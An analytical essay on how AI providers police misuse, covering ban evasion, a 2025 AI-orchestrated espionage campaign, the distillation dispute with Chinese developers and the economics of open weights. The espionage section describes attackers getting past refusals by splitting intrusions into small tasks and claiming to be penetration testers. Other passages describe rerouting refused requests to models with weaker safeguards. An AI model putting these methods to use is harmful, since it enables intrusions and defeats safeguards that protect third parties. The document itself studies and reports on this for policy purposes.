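A provider can ban accounts quickly, but the ban may not work for long, as the case of the platform for life scientists shows. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a grant application for research that might make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated because the work was to take place at a military institute, then banned the accounts and helped shut down the relay servers that disguised the users' locations. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was building the platform from ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and had changed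 it to send other companies' models the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

Providers also share what they find. Anthropic sends evidence to governments, victims and other AI companies, and a tip from OpenAI led it to a Kenyan operation that had moved between the two companies' services. Anthropic can also require some users to prove their identity, for instance when an account seems to be reselling Claude, and it bans those who don't.

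Finally, the provider can change the model or its filters for all users at once. When Anthropic found that rival developers were extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, it began showing users a summary of the reasoning. But a fix protects only the models the provider applies it to. According to Anthropic, employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

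### What monitoring has caught

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish regular reports on misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that by October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in 20 months. This is about two a month, for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The rate could be low because organised misuse is rare, or because OpenAI finds or publishes only a small part of it. A network may have one account or thousands, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people OpenAI has banned.

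Misuse has become more ambitious. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported an extortion scheme run with Claude Code, its tool for programming and running commands on a computer. It also reported North Korean job fraud and ransomware sold by a criminal with only basic coding skills. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while running. By May 2026, Google had found what it believes is the first attack tool developed with AI for a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the tool widely, but Google thinks finding it may have prevented that.

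The largest numbers concern distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When it banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has a commercial interest in stopping the copying. But the figures also make its own monitoring look weak, since this much use took place while the company was already looking for it.

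Anthropic's 2026 report often explains how the company found an operation, and how far the operation had got.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian operations | Daily broadcasts on FM radio |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Posts on one platform, with no real audience |
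| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Its own investigations of the region | At least 8,913 articles, most with little response from readers |
| A platform for manipulating Malaysian elections | Its own detection systems | About 1,000 fake accounts, with no sign of wider spread |
| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen | Its own investigation of suspected weapons work | A test launch, which appears to have failed |

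A provider can catch propaganda early because it sees people planning and writing it before they publish. But in the Yemeni case, Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and by the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Anthropic chose to publish these cases because they were notable or new, so we can't tell from them how early it catches misuse in general.

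### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a provider stopping an attack in progress. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

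The attackers built a program around Claude Code that divided each break-in into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. One copy might scan a network while another tested stolen passwords. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Both methods exploited the limit on trained refusals, since the model saw only part of the work and could not check the attackers' story.

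Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database, where it copied password data, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person then spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

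This speed helped expose the attackers. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several a second, faster than any human could type. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them, warning victims and working with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began work on systems to spot automated attacks earlier.

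The attackers had already stolen data by the time Anthropic banned their accounts. They also appear to have given other teams lasting access to some networks, and closing a Claude account doesn't end that access. Only the victims could remove the hidden accounts from their networks, and they needed Anthropic's warning to do it. Anthropic does not give the date of the first attack, so outsiders can't tell how long the group operated unnoticed.

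Claude's errors hindered the attackers. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully automatic attacks, but they are a poor safeguard because developers are trying to make their models more accurate for everyone.

The case supports hosting in one respect, since without Anthropic's logs the victims might have learned of the break-ins much later, and nobody could have described the method in such detail. It also shows that monitoring can help investigate misuse afterward yet fail to prevent the harm.

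### Access for vetted users

A security engineer testing a company's network and a spy attacking it may type the same request, so a provider can check who is asking before giving them the model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It offered the model for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, the model has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source software. Defenders who find such flaws first can repair them before attackers with the same model exploit them. Chmura expects models like this to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

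OpenAI offers registered organisations its most capable hacking models, while the public version of its flagship refuses advanced hacking requests. In June 2026 it made one specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse requests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key tests. Z.ai, as Zhipu calls itself outside China, vetted users only temporarily. It let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

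Vetting lets a company loosen its filters for people with a good reason to ask, so it wrongly refuses fewer of their requests. The company must also decide who counts as a defender. A large software firm can probably show that it qualifies more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, though the volunteer's code may need the help more. Vetted access can be expensive and hard to get, and Axios notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without these models. The security firm Aisle claims that its own system beats Mythos on several tests, but Aisle sells that system.

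The approach also makes approved users' accounts valuable to thieves. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed. Its investigators found no malicious activity on Mythos or Fable models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of distillation. This fits the claim that tighter access works. However, far fewer people could use Mythos, and the finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

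### How far the control reaches

Providers report on their own monitoring and benefit when hosting looks safe, but outsiders have confirmed some of the facts. Microsoft independently described a method of stealing data through hotel wifi that Anthropic saw a Russian group use, and the FBI issued a warning about a fake law-firm scam that OpenAI also found. This makes it more likely that the cases are real, but it can't show how many others the companies missed.

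One way to estimate how many operations a provider misses is to compare two independent searches. Ecologists count fish similarly, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose a provider found 40 operations, outside researchers found 10, and 4 were on both lists. The provider would have caught 4 of the outsiders' 10, or 40%, so its 40 finds suggest a total of about 100, of which it missed 60. The real total would probably be higher than such an estimate, because clumsy operations are easier for both sides to find. The tip about the radio propaganda shows that outsiders find cases a provider has overlooked. Auditors could also run harmless imitations of known attacks from ordinary accounts and measure how many the provider notices and how quickly. Either test would need the companies' cooperation, and the public would learn more from it than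 from another collection of successful cases.

Even perfect monitoring would cover only one company's service. OpenAI (2025) found that the people it bans increasingly use several AI models. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggest that the campaign went ahead without its help. The reports also describe a wider operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operation's own machines. OpenAI could refuse the request, ban the user and publish what it learned, but it could not stop the campaign.

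## How free accounts help and hinder misuse control

A provider can monitor only the people who use its service, so it has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to offer free access. Someone who can't afford $20 a month can use other chatbots, including open-weight models that run without any monitoring. If that person uses the provider's free chatbot instead, the provider can block dangerous requests and close the account. But free access also brings in hundreds of millions of people, a few of them dangerous, and the company knows little more about them than their email addresses.

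### When free access reduces harm

Whether free access helps depends partly on what misusers would do without it. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a chatbot for fraud and won't pay for one. A free service stops 600 of them, so 400 succeed. If the company closed the service and 300 succeeded with an unmonitored model while 700 gave up, there would be 100 fewer frauds. If 500 succeeded with the unmonitored model, there would be 100 more. Free access reduces misuse when the service stops a larger share of misusers than would give up without it. This comparison assumes that the unmonitored model is just as useful for fraud. The case for free access gets stronger as open-weight models improve and become easier to run, but it depends on effective monitoring.

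Users also show a provider kinds of misuse that it hadn't planned for. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour it had found in the most dangerous ones. The owners of those accounts stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems to carry out an attack, and no longer for their technical skill. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate biological research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. The company argues that AI providers now see threats that governments can't.

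Anthropic hasn't published how many of these accounts were free. A free plan's message limit makes it poorly suited to running many AI agents for hours, so the most serious hacking probably shows up mainly in paid and API accounts. Scams, propaganda and questions from angry or curious individuals need far fewer messages, so free users are likely to reveal more about those.

### Why free accounts are harder to police

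About eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay. Subscribers leave a payment card and a billing address, which investigators can compare across accounts. A free user may leave only an email address, and a guest without an account leaves no email address either. A banned subscriber loses the rest of the month they paid for and needs another way to pay before returning, while a banned free user can replace the account at almost no cost.

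Requiring payment only partly prevents misuse. The operator of the biology platform described earlier returned with new subscriptions within days of a ban. Anthropic also reports that networks of fraudulent accounts often use stolen payment cards, in which case the payment records lead to a victim of the theft. Requiring a card makes misuse harder for someone acting alone and helps investigators link accounts, but it doesn't reliably identify the person using them.

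### Finding 12,000 misusers among 1.2 billion users

The false flags described earlier are more numerous on a free tier because so many people use it. The example below uses OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and assumes, for illustration, that 12,000 of them, or one in 100,000, are serious misusers. No provider has published the true number.

Suppose a classifier checks every user once a week, catches 95% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 11,400 misusers and about 1.2 million honest users, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The company then runs a second check on only the flagged users, which keeps 90% of the correct flags and 0.5% of the false ones.

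| Stage | Misusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 11,400 | About 1,200,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 10,260 | About 6,000 | 63% |

The second check makes human review possible. If each flagged user takes ten minutes to review and reviewers spend 35 hours a week on reviews, the company would need about 5,800 reviewers after the first check and 77 after the second. At $30 an hour, that is about $315 million a year compared with $4 million. Each review costs $5, more than five years of advertising income from a free user at the rate worked out earlier, so a provider can't afford to have people check every flag.

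The company still needs human reviewers after the second check because more than a third of the remaining flags are wrong. If it automatically banned everyone still flagged, about 6,000 honest people would lose their accounts each week, or over 300,000 a year. The two checks would also miss 1,740 of the 12,000 misusers.

This improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. A nurse who asks about lethal doses of a medicine may look suspicious to any classifier that reads only her question. If the second check kept 5% of the false flags instead of 0.5%, 60,000 honest users would remain on the list and only about 15% of the flags would be right. To do better, the company needs other evidence, such as how long the account has existed, what its owner usually asks and whether it shares a payment card with banned accounts. Free accounts offer less of this evidence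 than paid ones, and guests offer almost none. Free users are therefore hard to police because the provider knows little about them, as well as because there are so many.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is realistic for a good filter. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, gives a rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's newest classifier, which detects attempts to copy Claude. But classifiers usually judge individual requests, so people who make many requests are more likely to be flagged. With a 0.1% error rate and 20 requests per person each week, about 2% of honest users would be wrongly flagged at least once in a given week, or 24 million people on a service with 1.2 billion users. In practice the errors would fall mostly on a smaller group, such as nurses, security students and crime writers, who would be flagged repeatedly.

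### Checks on who is using the service

Providers can limit what unknown users can do, or they can learn more about them. The simplest way to learn more is to require sign-in, which gives the company a history it can examine and an account it can close for each user. OpenAI stopped requiring this for ChatGPT in 2024. Restoring the requirement would shut out people who use shared computers or who want to ask an embarrassing question without creating a record under their name.

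Message limits save computing power and reduce how much harm one account can do. But they also interrupt students working on long assignments, and a misuser can get a larger allowance by opening more accounts. Requiring a phone number for each account makes extra accounts more expensive, because phone numbers are harder to get in bulk than email addresses. This requirement works best against people with little money. If each number cost $1, opening 24,000 accounts would cost $24,000, a trivial amount for a company that trains AI models, but a family that shares one phone might be able to open only one account.

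An identity document gives stronger evidence, and a provider can ask for it selectively. In the example above, it could ask only the 16,260 people left after the second check. This would spare nearly all other users, but some of the 6,000 honest people on the list would leave rather than hand over a passport. The provider would also miss misusers whom the classifiers never flagged.

Age prediction estimates whether someone is under 18 and gives likely minors a more restricted version. OpenAI began using it in ChatGPT in January 2026, based on signals such as the account's age, when its owner is active and the age they gave. Adults it mistakes for minors can restore full access with a selfie. Minors are much more common than serious misusers, so a larger share of flags will be right than in misuse detection, but the number of errors can still be huge. Suppose a tenth of 1.2 billion users are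 minors, and the system catches 90% of them but misjudges 5% of adults. Two thirds of its flags would be right, but 54 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the restricted version, and the system would miss 12 million minors. Guests' ages are harder to estimate because they have no account history.

A provider can also give unverified users a weaker model, much as Anthropic proposes to do in biology. A weaker model can do less damage, but an older one may have weaker safeguards, which is why Zhipu and the bird flu researcher turned to older models. A company that moves unverified users to an older model therefore has to update that model's filters.

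### Privacy and exclusion

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, debts and political opinions. An identity check connects these conversations to a legal name, which makes a data leak more damaging and the records more useful to a government that demands them. People whose government punishes dissent have the most to lose. A provider can reduce the danger by having another firm check the identity document and delete its copy, and by keeping only the result. Users still have to trust both firms to do this, and the provider can still connect the conversations to an account.

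Identity checks are also likely to exclude the people whom free access is meant to serve. Someone who can't pay for a subscription is more likely than a subscriber to lack a passport, a bank card or a phone of their own. If checking everyone stopped 2% of honest users, a service with 1.2 billion users would lose 24 million of them, or 2,000 for each of the 12,000 misusers. Some of the misusers would pass with someone else's documents.

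Both objections are strongest against checking every user's identity. They are weaker if the check applies only to flagged accounts or to a dangerous feature, such as advanced help with hacking, because most people would never face one. But selective checks depend on the provider's classifiers, which make the errors described above, so a nurse or a security student might have to identify herself several times when other users never do.

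### The distillation dispute

In 2026, claims that Chinese developers had used fake accounts to distill American models led to a conflict between governments. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were copying its models. Then, on 23 February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

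| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis, image recognition and operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%, although DeepSeek was the best known of the three. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It watched MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

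None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, also asked them for comment and noted that DeepSeek had not yet answered OpenAI's earlier claim. Critics objected that Anthropic's own methods of gathering training data had also been challenged (Fortune, 2026). In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That history weakens Anthropic's moral position, but it has no bearing on whether the fake accounts existed.

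Anthropic also had a political interest in the accusation. It supports US limits on selling advanced chips to China, and many people saw DeepSeek's success as a sign that these limits don't work. Anthropic replied that the Chinese companies' progress depended significantly on copying American models, and that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. The need for chips supports the limits, but copying also suggests a way around them, since distillation lets a company catch up with less computing than it would need to develop the same abilities alone.

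In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). China responded that its AI industry had progressed independently. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the charge and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

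Anthropic published more evidence in September, saying it had found campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. Alibaba's was the largest, as described earlier. Moonshot had held over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, about seven times as many as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. DeepSeek had held over 12.1 million in 14 days of July, about 80 times its February figure. Part of the increase may reflect better detection.

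These counts strengthen the claim that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but they don't measure how much of K3's ability came from those answers. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns gathered, which makes an effect on K3 plausible. Only Moonshot could test this directly, by retraining the model without the data. Outsiders can't check the counts, because Anthropic holds the logs.

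Some of the traffic came from people who didn't know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek also passed on requests without telling its customers. The conversations that Chinese developers sent to Claude contained names, email addresses and company documents, and one user appeared to be working on surveillance for the Chinese military. If this account is right, even someone who had read Moonshot's privacy policy could have been wrong about which company held their text, and a provider can learn a lot about strangers from what they send.

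In September several US agencies issued a joint warning about distillation on an "industrial scale". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique and that developers routinely use it on their own models. The two sides disagree about whether a company may use it on a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic also complains of fraudulent accounts and stolen cards, and the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't answer that complaint, which would stand even if distillation were lawful.

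The safety argument is that a copy of a model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can acquire dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject. But the copy's developer can add its own safeguards, so the danger depends on what that developer does.

### Whether the copying used free accounts

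Anthropic's reports on these campaigns describe paid and API access, and don't indicate that free chat accounts played a significant part. The February post describes accounts spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud services. According to the post, fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes, and Anthropic tightened its checks on them. Such programmes may come with free credits, so some of the use may have cost the copiers nothing, but Anthropic hasn't reported that any of it came from the free version of the Claude app.

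In February's figures, the accounts used for distillation averaged about 670 exchanges each in total, which a free user could reach over several months. At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged roughly 850 a day, which fits paid access better because it is far more than free plans allow. Distillation is therefore weak evidence against free chat accounts, and better evidence that charging money doesn't keep out a well-funded company willing to use false identities.

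### Anthropic's countermeasures

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had reduced copiers' data collection by around 90% to 99%. The company concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning because another model can learn more from it than from the answer alone.

Anthropic has restricted what developers can do with Claude's stored reasoning, with the strictest rules for API accounts created since 31 August. Two classifiers now block attempts to extract that reasoning. Anthropic also bans linked accounts faster, sometimes in under two hours, and sets lower limits for people who keep trying. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, in areas where it says its filters wrongly block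 fewer than 0.1% of legitimate ones.

A 0.1% false-positive rate is less of a problem when looking for copiers than when searching for 12,000 misusers, because copiers send so many requests. Suppose that one API request in 100 came from a copier and the classifiers caught 95% of them. In a million requests, they would flag 9,500 correctly and 990 wrongly, so about 91% of the flags would be right, compared with under 1% in the earlier example. That makes fast bans and charges for blocked requests easier to defend, though a customer whose request is wrongly blocked pays without getting an answer. Charges also can't deter people on a free plan, who have no bill.

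The new rules have also burdened honest developers, some of whom had to update their software to work with them. According to an Anthropic help page, a temporary setting for those who haven't finished updating can greatly increase the amount of text Claude generates, which customers pay for. Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers, CNN Chile reports. That is weak evidence of its motives, because it has a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

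If a 90% cut applied equally to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months, about 15 million would remain, almost as many as in the whole February complaint. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. This comparison is rough because Anthropic measures the amount of reasoning text that copiers extract, not the number of exchanges.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the figures come from Anthropic, have not been independently audited, and cover only its own platform. Anthropic expects the contest to continue and says it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences. Copiers also spread their requests across cloud services and other AI companies, so some of the traffic that disappeared from Anthropic's platform may have moved there.

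## Why companies publish model weights

A company that publishes a model's weights lets anyone copy the model for free, although it has paid for the same kind of research and training as a company that keeps its weights private. It therefore has to make money from something else. Meta sells adverts, DeepSeek sells access to its own servers, Google sells a larger model and Nvidia sells chips. Some Chinese developers now also want their biggest users to pay for a licence. Anthropic, by contrast, spends money and turns away paying customers to keep rivals from using Claude's answers to copy it.

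### Cheapening a rival's product

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheap petrol helps to sell cars, so a car maker could gain from giving petrol away if it cost little enough. The usual commercial explanation for why Meta began publishing its Llama models in 2023 is that they complement its other products.

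Meta earns its money from adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which generated most of its $59.36 billion in advertising revenue in one quarter of 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). It needs good AI for those apps but doesn't need to sell AI. If Llama cost $1 billion a year to develop, Meta would recover that if better AI raised its advertising revenue by a little over 0.4%. Free models also limit what OpenAI can charge and spare Meta from building its apps on a competitor's model. Outside programmers who adapt Llama write tools that Meta can use too.

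Fortune (2025) recalls a 2024 post in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described Meta as taking the "next steps towards open-source AI becoming the industry standard" and pointed out that its business doesn't depend on selling access to models. The Llama licence fits this explanation. It let almost everyone use the models for free, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users, the few large enough to compete with Meta, needed its permission.

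The petrol example leaves out a drawback of the plan, which is that anyone could use Llama to build a competing model. DeepSeek built some of its small R1 models by training Llama further.

### Why prices fall towards the cost of computing

DeepSeek sells the same model it gives away, and the attention R1's free weights attracted brought people to its website and app. The website had 451 million visits in December 2025, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

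But other hosts can also sell R1, and they don't have to pay for DeepSeek's research. Suppose a server with eight chips costs $24 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its customers. That is 18 million tokens an hour, or $1.33 of computing per million. If one host charges $4 per million, another can charge $3 and still make money, and a third can charge $2. Customers lose little by switching because the model is the same, so the price keeps falling until it is only a little above $1.33. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this competition among hosts, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks.

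A server that is busy only half the time costs its host $2.67 per million tokens, so a host with steadier traffic can charge less. Some hosts also cut costs by compressing a model, which can make its answers slightly worse.

The developer needs a higher price than the other hosts. Let *c* be the computing cost of a million tokens, *R* the developer's yearly research spending and *q* the number of tokens it sells in a year, in millions. Another host covers its costs at a price of *c*, but the developer needs:

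*c* + *R* ÷ *q*

A developer that spent $600 million on research and sold 1,000 trillion tokens would need an extra $0.60 per million tokens to recover that spending, so it would have to charge $1.93 where another host could charge $1.33. If it sold 100 trillion tokens, it would have to charge $7.33. A developer of open-weight models therefore needs very high volume, or some reason for customers to pay it more than they would pay other hosts.

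A developer that publishes its weights may keep an advantage over other hosts for a while. It can sell a new model on its own service before publishing the weights, and it usually knows best how to run the model efficiently. It can also offer subscriptions and programming tools that other hosts lack. If the model is very large, like Kimi K3, few other hosts can run it. These advantages fade as others catch up, and the developer has to pay for research on another model to renew them.

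OpenAI and Anthropic don't face this kind of competition, because they decide which cloud companies may offer their models. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored the same on a widely used index of model ability. Competition among hosts probably explains only part of that difference. Another cause, according to Luong, is that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software.

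### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts. The table covers the first half of 2026, with Z.ai's figures converted from yuan. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of serving customers.

| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 400% | 283% |
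| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |
| Run rate in August | $1.6 billion | $800 million |

The figures for Z.ai's revenue, margin and losses come from *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, a summary of the results in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim. MiniMax's figures come from the company itself (MiniMax, 2026), except for its research spending, which *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026) took from the full accounts. The Chinese business magazine Caixin reported both companies' run rates in *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) and *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026).

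Z.ai and MiniMax each spent more than twice their revenue on research. After the cost of serving customers, Z.ai had about $38 million left, which covered 12% of its research spending, and MiniMax had $21 million, which covered 7%.

In 2025 Z.ai earned 534 million yuan, or 73.7% of its revenue, by installing models on customers' own machines, according to Caixin. In the first half of 2026 its installation revenue fell by a fifth, to 129 million yuan, while sales through its own servers grew to 825 million yuan, 28 times their level a year earlier. Publishing weights may have hurt the installation business, since a customer with capable engineers can install the model without paying Z.ai. The company now depends on hosting its models, which anyone else may also do.

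The accounts also show that Z.ai's gross margin on hosting was between 15% and 31%, or higher if it lost money on installations. Its total gross profit was 252 million yuan. If installations made no profit, hosting earned all of it, a margin of 31%. If installations cost nothing to deliver, hosting earned the remaining 123 million, a margin of 15%. The hosting margin improved from a year earlier, when it was negative, as 杨 (2026) reports in *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*.

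Published weights probably don't explain the whole gap between these margins and Anthropic's 85%, because Anthropic's margin was only 12% a year earlier, when its weights were just as secret. Z.ai also faces a price war. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026), names Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among the rivals that have cut prices, and ByteDance keeps the leading models behind its Doubao chatbot closed. Export controls also limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, which makes serving customers more expensive.

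Rapid growth could make Z.ai self-supporting. Its August run rate was equivalent to $133 million a month, almost as much as its revenue for the whole first half. At a margin of 26.4%, a year at that rate would leave about $420 million, two thirds of its research costs at the first-half pace. A 40% margin would cover them all. MiniMax's run rate and margin would cover only about a quarter of its research costs.

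Investors have reason to be cautious about the run rates. If Z.ai kept earning at its August rate until December, it would take in about 6 billion yuan in 2026, but The Standard and Ekonomim cite analysts' forecasts of 5 billion and 4.45 billion. Some analysts may have made their forecasts before they knew the August figure. Z.ai's first-half revenue was about 30% below expectations, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026). J.P. Morgan expects Z.ai to make an adjusted profit by 2028.

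A shortage of computing capacity also limits how much Z.ai can sell, and the company admits that its service gets worse at busy times. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after it released K3 in July, probably for the same reason. Publishing the weights helps such a developer reach more customers, because hosts with more chips can serve those it can't. By default the developer earns nothing from those customers, so Z.ai is considering agreements under which global cloud companies would run its models and share the revenue.

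### Charging large users for a licence

A developer can also license a model so that small users run it free and large ones pay. Moonshot and Z.ai have moved in this direction. In 2025, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very little of successful products. Those with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. In late 2026, an investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

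A fee charged to every host could solve the problem in the formula above. If each host owed the developer $0.60 per million tokens, they would all have costs of $1.93 per million, and none could undercut the developer by not paying for research. Customers would pay for the fee through higher prices.

Charging hosts works only if they can't switch to something cheaper. Earlier versions under the MIT licence stay free, because a developer can't withdraw that permission from people who already have it. Other developers may also keep giving their models away. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters use the MIT licence or the similarly permissive Apache 2.0, compared with 29% of American ones. A developer that charges while its rivals don't would have to offer a clearly better model.

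The money is easiest to collect from companies that are easy to find. Amazon or Microsoft would probably pay rather than risk a lawsuit over a model they advertise publicly. A smaller firm can rename a model, adapt it and build it into a product, and the House committees complain that tracing such copies is very hard.

### Keeping the largest model closed

Google publishes its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini, its leading model, closed. It loses few sales by doing this, because people who want a model that runs on a laptop were unlikely to pay for Gemini instead. Programmers who learn to work with Gemma may later need a more capable model, and Google can sell them Gemini and the servers to run it on.

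Mistral, a French developer, published the weights of Mistral Small 3.1 in March 2025 but not those of the larger Mistral Medium 3, released two months later. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, for its own service. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when businesses adapt a free Qwen model and rent its servers to run it. It doesn't always keep its Max models closed. A Reuters report in August 2026 listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models.

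The arrangement makes money as long as customers need the large model for much of their work. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. Airbnb already uses Qwen for customer service. If small models become good enough for most paid work, a company that gives them away will be competing with its own product, and it may respond by publishing weaker models or delaying their release.

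OpenAI adopted the same arrangement in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2. After DeepSeek's success, Altman had said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. The change was smaller than his remark suggests, because OpenAI kept the weights of its flagships, GPT-5 and later Astra, to itself. The people most likely to use gpt-oss want to run a model on their own machines, which ChatGPT doesn't allow, so the release probably competed more with DeepSeek's and Meta's models than with OpenAI's own product.

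### Meta's changes of course

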